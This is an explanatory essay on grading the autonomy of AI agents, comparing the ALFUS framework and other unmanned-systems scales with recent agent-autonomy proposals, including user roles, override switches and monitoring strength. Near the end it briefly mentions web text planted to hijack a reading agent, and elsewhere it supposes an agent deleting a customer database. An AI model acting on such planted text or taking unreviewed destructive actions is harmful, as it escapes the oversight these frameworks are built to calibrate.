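# Grading the independence of AI agents: lessons from autonomy frameworks for unmanned systems

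## How engineers came to grade unmanned systems on three axes

An autonomy level is a step on a scale of how far a system acts without human involvement, which includes any planning, steering, approving or watching that people do while the system works. Engineers have drawn up such scales for undersea robots, drones and cars since the 1970s. The most familiar is probably the driving-automation scale from SAE (Society of Automotive Engineers), a standards body. *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2023) describes how manufacturers assign a vehicle to one of six levels according to how much a human takes part in controlling it.

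Researchers now want something similar for AI agents. An AI agent is software built around one or more AI models, usually language models, that takes actions in an environment through tools. A language model by itself only produces text. The surrounding software turns some of that text into actions, such as running a command, editing a file or sending an email, and feeds the results back to the model, which produces the next step. A grade would put a number on the difference between a user who approves every command before it runs and one who hands the agent a job in the evening and looks at the result in the morning.

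Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, describe military users who had struggled for years to find a common way to state what they required of an unmanned vehicle. A buyer can write a grade into a specification, and a test range can verify it. A grade can also help decide what a vehicle is permitted to do. Huang and colleagues suggest that graded environments could help certify robots for particular search-and-rescue operations, and they postulate that the risk of a mission grows with the gap between the capability it requires and the capability the vehicle has. All of this also applies to a company deciding which jobs an AI agent may do unattended.

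ALFUS, the framework in that 2007 volume, separates how complex the task is, how difficult the environment is, and how little a human has to do. Researchers disagree about whether the same separation suits AI agents. Some would grade all three, while others would grade only the role left to the user, put capability and permission on separate scales, or refuse to give a system any fixed level.

### The single scales

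In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people and computers can share the remote control of undersea vehicles, manipulator arms and sensors. Their ten-level scale starts with an operator who does everything. Over the next four levels, the computer first suggests alternatives, then narrows them down, then offers a single action, and then carries out that action if the operator approves. *Autonomy and Unmanned Vehicles Augmented Reactive Mission-Motion Planning Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) lists the sixth level as giving the operator only a limited time to object, and the seventh as letting the computer act first and inform the operator afterwards. At the top level, nobody supervises. The level depends on how a person and a computer divide a decision, regardless of how hard the decision is.

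In 2002, Bruce Clough of the US Air Force Research Laboratory built a different scale for drones, the Autonomous Control Level chart. According to *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (2020), radio-controlled aircraft sit at level 0 and each higher level adds functions. Level 1 adds flying a pre-planned mission, level 2 adds switching between stored plans as the situation changes, and levels 3 to 5 add coping with faults and contingencies. That summary gives the chart nine levels, whereas *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems* counts eleven and lists perception, analysis, decision making and capability among the metrics behind them. Air & Space Forces Magazine later quoted the laboratory's team describing its work as designing algorithms, "agents if you will".

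A drone rates higher on Clough's scale as it gains abilities, and higher on Sheridan and Verplank's as it leaves less to its operator. The two ratings don't necessarily rise together, so two offices using different scales could each grade the same aircraft correctly and still disagree.

### The working group

By 2003 the Army Science Board also had a set of levels. An early draft report from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, called it imperative that the agencies build on one another's efforts and aim for a consistent approach across government. Huang, Messina and colleagues wrote in *Autonomy Measures for Robots* that robots were becoming more autonomous, but that the field had no commonly accepted terms or measures for how autonomous a robot was.

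NIST hosted the first ALFUS workshop on 18 July 2003. People from more than twenty military and civilian government organisations presented their aircraft, ground vehicles, surface vessels and underwater vehicles, along with the metrics they already used. Sixteen more workshops followed by August 2007. At first, only government staff and their contractors could take part. In 2004 the group brought in the Army's Future Combat System because it involved the Defense Department's largest family of robots expected to become more autonomous, and its engineers needed the same definitions at the same time. Later the workshops opened to everyone in the field. The Army's influence shows in the framework, which includes ammunition and rules of engagement among the factors that make a mission complex, and decoys and enemy fire among those that make an environment complex. Huang and colleagues acknowledge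 the military emphasis and expect other applications to need their own considerations.

The group settled its vocabulary first. Huang (2004) edited a volume of terminology, *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, and the 2007 volume takes its definition of autonomy from it. Autonomy is defined there as a system's own integrated ability to sense, perceive, analyse, communicate, plan, decide and act, so as to achieve its goals "as assigned". Somebody else sets the goals, and autonomy in this sense concerns how much of the work of reaching them the machine does itself. The group named the seven abilities the root autonomous capabilities and left open whether to add learning and world modelling.

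The group defined an unmanned system as a powered physical system, with no human operator aboard, that acts on the physical world to carry out assigned tasks. It may be stationary, but missiles, rockets and artillery do not count. On a plain reading, neither does a language-model agent that edits a spreadsheet. The group came closer to covering software when it considered factories. There it defined a "logical" unmanned system as a non-physical entity, such as the program that manages production, that interacts with unmanned systems and forms an integrated part of the operation. A production order is then treated as a mission, and drilling a hole as a low-level task. But each of the examples still includes a physical machine, real or simulated. Later writers have had to extend these ideas themselves to agents whose whole environment consists of files, websites and other programs.

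### The three axes and their metrics

ALFUS calls its full description of a system contextual autonomous capability, which consists of the missions the system can perform, the environments in which it can perform them, and the human independence that people can allow it while it does so. The definition mixes what a system can do, in the first two parts, with what people can let it do, in the third. The group's standard illustration of why the third part is not enough was the washing machine, which needs no help during a cycle but which nobody considers highly autonomous. Each part has its own axis, and the score for an axis is a weighted average of the scores on its metrics.

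ALFUS uses the term **mission complexity** for task complexity, or how demanding the assigned work is regardless of who does it. One metric counts the levels and subtasks into which a mission breaks down. A full military decomposition may run from a division through battalions and platoons to a single vehicle, then to the vehicle's skills and finally to its actuators. Another metric covers the decision space, meaning the number of choices and how tightly one choice constrains the next. For dynamic planning, an evaluator can record the percentage of the mission that the system can perform without a plan made beforehand. A small operation can still score high. Huang and colleagues note that getting one vehicle through busy traffic, or having it try to identify a person in a large city, may be complex because of the knowledge or uncertainty involved.

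**Environmental complexity** is how hard the surroundings make the work, through change, uncertainty, hazards or adversaries. The variability metric covers how fast, how much and in what pattern the surroundings change. Changes may follow a pattern, as in road traffic, or be random, as on a battlefield. The observability metric counts the features the system recognises and measures how faithfully it recognises them. The group drafted numerical ranges for obstacles, with density running from fewer than ten per square kilometre to a thousand, and frequency from one in more than five minutes to ten per second. The group also explored a general measure, the ratio of possible choices to correct ones, that would not depend on lists of terrain and weather.

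**Human independence** rises as human involvement falls. Here the group proposed three metrics that an evaluator could apply fairly directly:

- the ratio of human intervention time to mission time, that is, the share of the mission during which operators interact with the system;
- the portion of the mission plan that a human generates in advance;
- the level at which the human gives instructions, from assigning a whole mission at the high end, through strategic goals, tactical goals, tasks and routes, down to operating the servo motors.

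The candidates also include Sheridan's levels of interaction with automation, under the name "robotic independence". An older scale for autonomy as a whole thus became a possible component of one axis.

The intervention ratio is the nearest ALFUS comes to a simple formula:

*intervention ratio = time operators spend interacting with the system ÷ total mission time*

Suppose a ground vehicle surveys a road for two hours. If its operator spends thirty minutes of that time interacting with it, the ratio is 25%, and if the operator spends an hour, it is 50%. Huang and colleagues set such figures beside verbal descriptions in a table of reference levels from 0 to 10, condensed below.

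| Reference level | Human independence | Interaction time | Mission | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | System performs on its own and negotiates with the appropriate people | Approaching zero | Joint missions by teams of teams, with planning entirely in real time | Least margin for error, most change, risk and uncertainty |
| 7 to 9 | Human provides strategic goals; system informs the human | 6 to 35% | Team missions, with much real-time planning | Highly dynamic, complex, adversarial |
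| 4 to 6 | Human provides tactical goals and approves decisions | 36 to 65% | Single-vehicle tasks, with limited real-time planning | Dynamic but simple |
| 1 to 3 | Human decides and provides waypoints | 66 to 95% | Tasks and skills of a subsystem | Static and simple |
| 0 | Remote control | No figure | Simplest, binary tasks | Static and simple |

The road survey with thirty minutes of interaction falls in levels 7 to 9, and the one with an hour falls in levels 4 to 6. A vehicle can score differently on each of the three axes, for example 8 for human independence and 2 for its environment, which is why the table has a separate column for each.

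The scale has eleven levels, but each band covers three of them, so the ratio alone cannot separate a 7 from a 9. The ratio also doesn't distinguish half an hour of using the joystick from half an hour of watching a video feed. To address this, the group considered splitting interaction time into actuation, monitoring and gathering sensor data, but left that for further study. It presented the table as a set of intermediate summaries from which each programme could define its own levels.

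Instead of measuring interaction time, a programme can set the level of human independence by who performs the root capabilities. At the lowest level, a human controls all of them from outside the vehicle. The next levels are "human lead", "shared", a level at which the system controls more than the human does, and full autonomy. "Shared" need not mean exactly half; Huang and colleagues give 45 to 55% as a possible range and allow a programme to choose another. The Future Combat System's lead contractor used five levels of this kind: remote control, teleoperation, human directed, human aided and autonomous. This method and the time ratio can give different results. For example, an operator may watch every minute of a mission while the vehicle does all the sensing, planning and driving. Interaction time is then high if watching counts as interaction, but the operator performs almost none of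 the root capabilities. The group's guideline for such cases is to define the level by how much the system does, even if humans take part all the time.

### What "level of autonomy" came to mean

Huang and colleagues record in an appendix of historical notes that the group changed its mind about its central term. At the first workshop, "level of autonomy" covered all three axes together. *Toward a Generic Model for Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS)* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2003), a paper from the same year, described levels of autonomy in three tiers (subsystem, system, and system of systems) and divided each tier further by task complexity, environmental complexity, human involvement and a set of quality factors. In that usage, a high level of autonomy meant roughly that a system did difficult tasks in difficult environments with little human help.

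The group later used "level of autonomy" to mean human independence alone. It treated task and environment as the context for interpreting that level, and gave the combination of all three a new name, "contextual autonomous capability."

A good test case from the workshops was whether an ant has the same level of autonomy as an unmanned vehicle if both operate without human help. Under the later convention it might, because both can score at the top of the human-independence axis, and any difference between them will appear in the mission and environment scores. Under the first convention the ant would presumably have scored lower, since its missions count towards the level itself. The answer depends on where the group records a difference that everybody could already see, and it chose to record it outside the autonomy level. This did not fully settle the matter, because the group was still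 unsure whether levels should apply across all systems or only within a class, such as aircraft or off-road vehicles.

The group also made smaller changes to two of the axes. The human axis was first called "human-robot interaction", which falls as a vehicle becomes more independent, so the group reversed it to make all three scales run in the same direction. The group also changed "environmental difficulty" to "environmental complexity" because it found the first name too subjective. Some participants worried that mission and environment were too closely linked to be separate axes, and the group considered merging them before deciding to keep all three.

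The 2007 volume has no separate axis for the quality factors of 2003. Huang and colleagues include tolerances, repeatability and safety margins in the mission goals, so a system that does the job badly has not, strictly speaking, met those goals. They also raise the possibility of a fourth axis for the performer itself, including how many missions it can handle at once and the overhead of switching between them, but leave this undecided.

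The earlier, broader meaning of "autonomy" partly survived. The framework still has "autonomy levels" in its title, though it now covers more than independence from humans. The 2007 volume also repeats the formal definition from the 2004 terminology, in which a level of autonomy is a set of progressive indices of a system's capability to perform assigned autonomous missions. That definition seems to use the broad sense, and only the commentary below it restricts the term to independence from humans. A reader who sees "autonomy level 8" in this literature therefore has to find out which convention the writer followed. The same care is necessary with AI agents, where "highly autonomous" may describe a program that nobody watches or one that can do very difficult things.

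### What the 2007 document left undefined

Many of the scales are unfinished in the 2007 volume. The scale for the metric on the robot's search space and its share of workable choices is listed as "to be defined". For the rate at which an environment changes, the group proposed none, slow, medium and fast, but did not say where slow ends and medium begins. Operator workload is rated low, medium or high, also without defined boundaries, and Huang and colleagues ask what to measure: the number of screens an operator has to handle, the mouse clicks a task requires, or the percentage of time for which the operator can look away.

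Terrain was also hard to grade. The draft list of soils includes sand, clay, grass and gravel, but soil type alone is a poor guide to difficulty, since clay may be easy to cross until a hard rain makes it almost impossible for a light vehicle. The group had no formulas for combining such factors and no guidelines for weighting them, so for the time being a metric could only be relevant or irrelevant. It also conceded that the three axes overlap. It had not decided whether a level describes a system in general or at a given moment, since conditions change during a mission and all three scores may change with them. Developing easy-to-use scales was high on its list of remaining work.

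In 2007, ALFUS provided a vocabulary and a long list of things worth measuring, but only an outline of how to measure them. Two teams could apply it carefully to the same vehicle and report different numbers, because each would have had to invent part of the scale. This is a serious limitation when testing a vehicle or deciding what it is permitted to do. It matters less when a buyer and a builder are discussing a vehicle, because they can agree on their own scale as long as they don't confuse the axes.

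Huang notes in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume I*, a second version of the terminology, that the working group later formed the Performance Measures Subcommittee at SAE. Testers have continued to use the axes. The *DECISIVE Test Methods Handbook* (2022), which covers small drones in underground and cramped indoor spaces, has a score for each axis and a fourth that combines them, all computed from the results of its other tests. The handbook had to define the scores itself. Its environmental complexity score has become a grade for the drone, with a zero given to one that cannot perform efficiently even in surroundings of low complexity.

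## The case for grading task, environment and human involvement separately

On a scale that records only human involvement, the washing machine that Huang and colleagues used as their example should score near the top, alongside a robot that finds its own way through a collapsed building. The high score is accurate, since the owner has nothing to do during the wash, but it doesn't help anyone decide what else the machine could do unattended. The machine repeats a fixed programme, and very little happens inside the drum that its designers did not expect. A one-axis scale leaves out these facts about the task and the environment.

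The ant example from the workshops supports the same conclusion, because an ant might earn the same independence score as a robot. Huang and colleagues advise a programme to understand its missions and the environments where they will take place before stating how much independence it requires.

Suppose one AI agent spends the night sorting a company's incoming mail into folders and another spends it rewriting the payroll system, and neither asks anyone for anything until morning. Both would get a top score for independence from humans. But a manager who has watched the mail agent work well for a month has learned almost nothing about whether to leave the payroll agent unsupervised.

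### Risk as a gap on any axis

The ALFUS postulate about risk gives a reason to keep the three scores apart when deciding what to permit. The gap between required and available capability may lie on any one of the three axes or on all of them. Huang and colleagues give no formula, but one way to write the gap for a single axis is:

*gap = required level − available level, or zero if the vehicle meets the requirement*

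Suppose a mission requires level 5 for its task, 7 for its environment and 6 for human independence, and a vehicle scores 8, 4 and 6. Both sets add up to 18, so comparing the totals would not reveal a problem. The separate scores show that the vehicle falls three levels short on environment. Its spare ability at complex tasks won't help much if, for example, it can't see through smoke.

Knowing which axis an agent falls short on also helps its operator choose a remedy. If the agent can repair software but copes badly when other engineers change the files while it works, the operator can give it a copy that nobody else edits. If it handles those changes well but tends to need a question answered halfway through, someone can stay available to answer. If the repair itself is too hard, someone can split it into smaller jobs. The operator would not know from a single low grade which of these to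 try.

The postulate is plausible, but Huang and colleagues offer no accident data to support it, and they note that some risk may remain even when a vehicle meets every requirement. They also acknowledge that autonomy levels need not be evenly spaced, so a gap of three levels near the bottom of a scale may carry a different risk from the same gap near the top. The postulate is more useful for finding shortfalls than for calculating risk.

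### Four components of agenticness

In December 2023 a team at OpenAI published a white paper on keeping AI agents safe and accountable. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, saw no clear line between agents and other AI systems, so they proposed a matter of degree, which they called agenticness. It is how far a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". They break this definition into four components:

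- Goal complexity is how challenging the system's goal would be for a human, and how wide a range of goals the system could achieve. A system that correctly answers analytical questions about programming and law has more of it than one that only sorts the same questions into "programming" and "law".
- Environmental complexity is how complex the surroundings are in which the system can still achieve the goal. It increases when the work crosses domains, involves several parties, runs over a long period or requires several external tools. A program that plays every board game expertly has more of it than a program that plays only chess.
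- Adaptability is how well the system reacts to novel or unexpected circumstances. Rule-based customer-service software has less of it than a human representative, who can deal with a request that nobody has made before.
- Independent execution is how far the system can reliably achieve its goals with limited human intervention or supervision. A car that drives itself in certain circumstances has more of it than one that needs a driver at all times.

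Shavit and colleagues define no levels for any of these components. In a 2024 talk on the OpenAI forum, Shavit described a continuum along which a system becomes more agentic as any of them increases. Developers can also raise the components by different means. In the white paper's example, language models gain independent execution when developers let them run code, and adaptability when developers let them browse the web.

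Shavit and colleagues distinguish agenticness from a system's performance on a given task and from the generality of its capabilities, but two of their components partly overlap with these. Goal complexity includes the range of goals, which is a kind of generality, and independent execution requires reliability, which is a kind of performance. An agent that works alone but fails half the time would therefore score lower for independence even though nobody helped it, whereas its failures would not lower its score on the ALFUS axis for human independence.

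Their discussion of testing gives a good reason to look at the task separately even when the supervision stays the same. An agent often has to get a long sequence of actions right, so small chances of error at each step add up. If every step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, a task of ten steps succeeds about 90% of the time and a task of a hundred steps about 37%. The user does nothing in either case, so a grade for the user's part alone would be the same for a fairly dependable agent and one that usually fails.

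### Four dimensions with levels

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) proposed levels for grading AI agents that policymakers could use. They compared seven definitions of an agent, published between 1995 and 2024, and drew four properties from them: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They graded each from level 0 to level 5.

**Autonomy** here means the capacity to act without external direction or control. That control usually comes from a principal, the person or group that directs the agent, though another AI system can also be the principal. The levels of autonomy are adapted from the SAE scale for cars.

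**Goal complexity** is how hard a goal is to plan for and carry out. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare a goal to a maze, which becomes harder with more steps, more choices at each junction and more things to do in parallel. Constraints, such as having to avoid a particular side effect, also make a goal harder. As a practical measure, they suggest the length of the tasks an agent can reliably complete, with human effort on comparable tasks as the baseline.

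**Generality** is the breadth of roles, contexts and tasks in which an agent works effectively. The table condenses the levels for these three dimensions.

| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No goal | No ability in any domain |
| 1 | Does a single task automatically; principal directly oversees the rest | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One specific task, such as a single game |
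| 2 | Does a range of tasks; principal stays engaged and ready to take over | One goal that needs a more complex sequence of actions | A set of closely related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | Does most tasks; principal contributes to critical decisions | Divides a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Several domains that need different cognitive abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks in certain circumstances; principal oversees it outside them | Balances and orders many subgoals, some of them hard in themselves | Most domains of human cognitive work |
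| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight or control | Generates its own goals and interprets vague ones | All human cognitive tasks |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel build efficacy from two parts, the agent's causal impact within its environment and the kind of environment it acts in. They grade causal impact as observation only, minor, intermediate or comprehensive. In a simulated environment, the agent's actions stay inside a controlled space that people can often reset. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people who interpret its output or act on it. In a physical environment, it acts directly on tangible objects, perhaps irreversibly.

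A matrix turns the two parts into a level. If minor, intermediate and comprehensive impact count as 1, 2 and 3, and simulated, mediated and physical environments also count as 1, 2 and 3, every entry in the matrix follows from one sum:

*efficacy level = impact + environment − 1*

In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix, an agent that can only observe gets level 0 in every environment. An agent with minor impact in a physical environment gets 1 + 3 − 1 = 3, and so does one with intermediate impact in a mediated environment, 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. One step of impact therefore raises the level as much as one step of environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the matrix a heuristic and say that its weightings may need adjustment for particular uses.

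They also suggest measuring impact by "empowerment", a measure from earlier robotics research of how much an agent's actions can influence what it later senses. On their proposed scale from 0 to 1, minor impact ends at 0.33 and comprehensive impact begins at 0.67. They propose this as future work and do not calculate empowerment for any of their example systems.

### A worked profile

A profile is a set of scores, one per fact, that are not combined. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw up four profiles. The one closest to today's AI agents is for Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to tools such as a web browser.

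The agent is rated level 3 for autonomy because it can carry out long sequences of actions without direct human supervision. It gets level 4 for goal complexity because it can coordinate several objectives and follow longer plans than an ordinary chatbot. It gets level 3 for generality because it combines language understanding, computer operation and analysis.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate the model's efficacy at level 3 because it acts mainly in a mediated environment but can shape the world more directly by sending requests to other programs. However, their definition of a mediated environment requires a person between the output and its effect. When an agent deletes a customer database, no person stands in between, and the database is neither a simulation nor a tangible object. Live software, where most AI agents work, therefore has no obvious place among their three kinds of environment.

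The argument for separate grades is clearest when the four profiles are side by side. AlphaGo is a program that plays the board game Go, ChatGPT-3.5 is a chatbot without tools, and Waymo makes self-driving cars.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
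| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy score but differ on everything else. AlphaGo can change only the state of a game, while Claude can operate a computer. The washing machine is a simpler example of the same problem. AlphaGo might belong at level 4, "all tasks in certain circumstances", since it chooses every move by itself. It would then have the same autonomy score as a car in traffic, which would strengthen the case for the other three columns.

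Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also use the dimensions for different decisions. They would match the strength of oversight to autonomy. An agent at level 1 might need only periodic review, while one at level 4 might need continuous monitoring and a way to override the agent. Efficacy indicates how much harm is possible and therefore which safety measures are appropriate. Goal complexity affects how people can check the agent's work. They can compare a summarising agent's output with human-written summaries, but they may be unable to judge a long plan that trades off competing aims. Generality affects whether the rules for one sector are enough. A regulator who knew only an overall grade would still have to work out which of these measures a system needs.

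The acceptable level on one dimension sometimes depends on the level on another. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel regard full autonomy as undesirable unless the system's efficacy is wholly contained, its capabilities are limited and its developers have robustly aligned it. Applying such a rule requires a separate score for what the agent can affect.

### How the divisions line up

The newer proposals agree about two of the three ALFUS axes. The table shows each factor's nearest counterpart, if it has one.

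| ALFUS | Shavit and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
|---|---|---|
| Mission complexity | Goal complexity, which also includes the range of goals | Goal complexity |
| Environmental complexity | Environmental complexity | No direct counterpart; efficacy grades the environment by its consequences |
| Human independence | Independent execution, which also includes reliability | Autonomy |
| No separate axis; adaptation is part of mission complexity | Adaptability | No separate dimension; adapting to change is part of goal complexity |
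| No separate axis | No counterpart | Efficacy |
| No separate axis | Partly covered by goal complexity | Generality |
| Interaction time and operator workload, within human independence | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| Adversaries, within mission and environmental complexity | No explicit counterpart | No counterpart |

The most important difference is in the environment row. ALFUS gives an environment a high score if it makes the work hard, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give it a high score if actions there have serious and lasting effects. An environment can score high on one scale and low on the other. A simulated city full of erratic drivers is difficult but harmless, whereas a hospital's medication records may be very easy to edit but dangerous to get wrong. An evaluator who wanted to know both would need to score difficulty and consequences separately.

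ALFUS has a corresponding weakness in its risk postulate, which concerns the gap between requirement and capability but has no separate term for how bad the outcome would be. A mail-sorting agent and a payroll agent with equal gaps would appear equally risky. Efficacy supplies some of the missing information about outcomes.

The newer proposals also omit things that the military frameworks covered. The military engineers included enemies and decoys in their descriptions of missions and environments, and an agent that reads web pages can meet a version of both in text planted to hijack it. Shavit and colleagues discuss such attacks elsewhere in their paper but do not include adversaries among their examples of environmental complexity, so a web page with a hidden attack might get the same grade as one without. Neither proposal has a counterpart to the ALFUS metrics for how much time and effort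 people put in, so "limited" supervision is described rather than measured.

Neither paper cites ALFUS, and the resemblance is not evidence that the newer divisions descend from it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite a 2016 review of automation taxonomies and the SAE driving scale, which they credit as the model for their autonomy levels. They also cite Shavit and colleagues, whose definition of agentic systems is one of the seven they compared, so the two proposals are not independent confirmations of each other. It is still suggestive that people who started from robots and people who started from language models both found that they needed to describe the task as well as the supervision.

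### The cost of more dimensions

Critics can object that grading each dimension separately takes more work and gives evaluators more ways to disagree. Choosing one of five roles for the user takes one judgement, while grading four dimensions on six levels each takes four and allows 1,296 different profiles. If two evaluators agree 80% of the time on each dimension, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on the whole profile only about 41% of the time.

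ALFUS provides some of the evidence for this objection. Huang and colleagues considered deriving a vehicle's levels from all the missions it performs, but noted that breaking down every mission in every required environment would take "an enormous amount of effort". They also warned that ratings of operator workload can be highly subjective, because different evaluators may see different aspects of the same work.

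AI agents may make the problem worse. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that agents built on the same model can have hugely different profiles depending on their tools and surroundings, and that adding memory or a new tool can change an agent's profile again. They see a case for reappraising each deployment regularly, so an organisation would have to repeat the work of grading.

Researchers also haven't settled on which dimensions to use. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) organises its survey around five: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence. ALFUS and the two earlier proposals have no separate category for temporal coherence, the ability to stay consistent across memory, context and intent. Environmental interaction has six components. For one of them, tool use, Lassiter and Bent describe a benchmark with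 ten measures, including whether the agent picked the right tool and whether it supplied the right details. They also report that evaluation remains limited or inconsistent in some areas.

Supporters of separate grading can answer that a programme doesn't have to measure everything, since Huang and colleagues say it may apply the three axes independently and leave out irrelevant metrics. They also divide the framework into layers, so that a buyer can discuss requirements using three scores while a test team works with the detailed metrics underneath. They keep all three axes, despite the overlap between them, because each draws attention to something an evaluator ought to consider.

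Shavit and colleagues suggest a similar way to save effort when testing AI agents. One early developer of an agent that troubleshoots problems on Amazon's cloud service tested the agent's information gathering, calculations and reasoning separately. When a job has too many subtasks to test this way, Shavit and colleagues propose testing the riskiest actions first, such as financial transactions. They add that success on separate subtasks doesn't prove that an agent can chain them together, so the agent still needs to be tested on the whole job under realistic conditions.

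Separate scores also help when evaluators disagree, because they show where the disagreement lies. The two evaluators who match on a complete profile only 41% of the time still agree, on average, on 3.2 of its four scores. If they gave a single overall grade, they would have to weigh the same four matters privately, and a difference between their grades would not reveal its cause. Somebody has to make those judgements before leaving an agent to work unattended, even if the scale covers only human involvement. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that without gradations, regulators may apply identical standards to very different agents, burdening some needlessly and leaving dangerous gaps in the oversight of others.

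This answers the complaint about effort better than the complaint about disagreement. Locating a dispute helps two engineers who can then resolve it, but it helps much less when a permission depends on whether an agent is at level 3 or level 4. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assigned the scores in their four profiles by describing what each system can do, with no test that a second evaluator could repeat. They leave the choice and validation of metrics to future work.

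## The case for grading only the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as how far its developers have designed it to operate without user involvement, and grade it by the role that remains for the user. Their scale relies on facts such as whether a program has a button for taking over its work. Two careful evaluators will probably agree about that, even though they may disagree about how hard a goal is.

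The user is whoever makes the initial request, which may be another AI agent. If someone asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot passes it to a specialist medical agent, the chatbot is the medical agent's user. The medical agent may ask the chatbot questions, but that doesn't make it the chatbot's user, because it didn't start the exchange.

### The five roles

The table condenses the levels, with examples as the products stood in June 2025.

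| Level and user's role | Division of work | Control the user keeps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | User plans and decides; agent helps on request | Manages the plan; calls on the agent, or approves its suggestions, before it acts | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2, collaborator | User and agent both plan, delegate and carry out tasks | Can edit the agent's work or take it over at any point | OpenAI's Operator |
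| 3, consultant | Agent plans and does most tasks, and asks for expertise and preferences | Can give detailed feedback and request changes, but may be unable to take over | Gemini Deep Research |
| 4, approver | Agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants approval for a consequential action | Approves or rejects; can set in advance which actions need approval | Devin, a software-engineering agent |
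| 5, observer | Agent plans and does everything | Can read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch | The AI Scientist, a research agent |

Collaborators can change the agent's work themselves, but consultants have to ask the agent to change it. Whether a user is a consultant or an approver depends on what the agent asks. A level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from a report, while a level 4 agent chooses a format and asks the user to confirm it.

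### One request at five levels

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with a single imaginary agent. Its model can operate a computer through the graphical interface, and the agent has tools for navigating that interface, browsing the web, running code and writing documents. It shares an ordinary computer with its user. At every level, the user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

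At level 1, the user decides to read reports before looking at data. The agent suggests search terms when the user opens a search engine, summarises reports on request, and offers code completions when the user starts to plot the data. The agent may be able to plan the whole project, but the user does the planning.

At level 2, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The user assigns the reading and summarising to the agent and works on the hypotheses and data analysis in parallel. When the agent can't get past a paywall, it notifies the user, who decides to skip the article. If the agent gets stuck in a loop or cites papers that don't exist, the user can take over.

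At level 3, the agent proposes a plan that ends with collecting data. The user says they would rather see the research questions first, so the agent produces a new plan without data collection. As it works, the agent asks which parts of the literature to explore further and checks its references with the user. The user can pause it, comment on its findings and have it redo a step.

At level 4, the user can specify before the agent starts that, for example, every login screen needs approval. The agent shows its plan but doesn't ask for comments. It requests passwords for some databases, skips other articles it can't open, and chooses the datasets itself. When an analysis tool requires an access key, the agent asks for one, and if the user doesn't provide it, changes the analysis to avoid the tool. It then proposes a casual, bulleted report and waits for the user to say yes or no.

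At level 5, the user hears nothing until the report is finished. The agent revises its plan when it meets obstacles, downloads data, writes the analysis code and edits the text several times. The user can follow the logs or shut the agent down but can't redirect it.

The five versions are hypothetical, so they can't show which level would produce the best report. But they make it plausible that a developer could offer the same model and tools at any of the five levels.

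### Agency and autonomy

Earlier writers often used "agency" and "autonomy" interchangeably. Feng and colleagues define agency as the capacity to form an intention to act and carry it out, using "intention" broadly enough to cover software. An agent's tools limit its agency. In their example, an agent that can call a calculator but can't browse the web has little agency. It still has high autonomy if it runs continuously in the background of an application and processes large volumes of calculations unsupervised. Another agent might have many tools but ask for feedback before using them, which gives it more agency and less autonomy.

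A developer who is worried about an agent can therefore take away a tool or add a point where it must consult someone. A scale that merged agency with autonomy would make it harder to see which remedy the developer had used.

Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from capability. An agent that does well on benchmarks still has a low level of autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a much weaker agent can work alone on simple, well-defined tasks. They accept that capability and environment influence autonomy, but they want developers to choose the level deliberately instead of letting it rise as models improve.

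They suggest level 1 for expert work in which mistakes have serious consequences or somebody must be legally accountable. Level 2 suits people who want to learn, such as a language student who would gain little from having every sentence translated. Level 4 suits work with many low-stakes decisions. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but that it might be justified in a closed environment, or where the material is so complex that a user's interventions would make the result worse.

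Nearly all of this guidance depends on the task or the environment. A developer therefore has to consider both to choose an agent's level sensibly, even though recording the level doesn't require describing either.

### What a level leaves out when it stands alone

By 2007 the ALFUS working group had also narrowed "level of autonomy" to human independence, but its full description of a system still included the mission and the environment. Feng and colleagues use "level" in nearly the same narrow sense without requiring scores for the other two. They do specify the tools and environment in their example, and their proposed certificates would apply only to a particular agent in a particular environment. But the level alone doesn't convey this context. Both the calculator agent and an agent that rewrites a payroll system overnight with nobody able to intervene are at level 5.

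Even the user's role is hard to interpret without knowing the agent's task. Suppose two level 4 agents must ask before spending more than $500. One buys equipment and asks several times a day. The other edits customer records, which costs nothing, so it never asks. Both users are approvers by design, but in practice the second agent behaves like a level 5 agent until it gets stuck.

Feng and colleagues settle how to count an operator who only watches, which the ALFUS working group never did. They look at what the user can do, so someone who can only read the logs and press the off-switch is an observer, whether they watch every minute or never open the logs. ALFUS would have shown that difference in its figure for interaction time.

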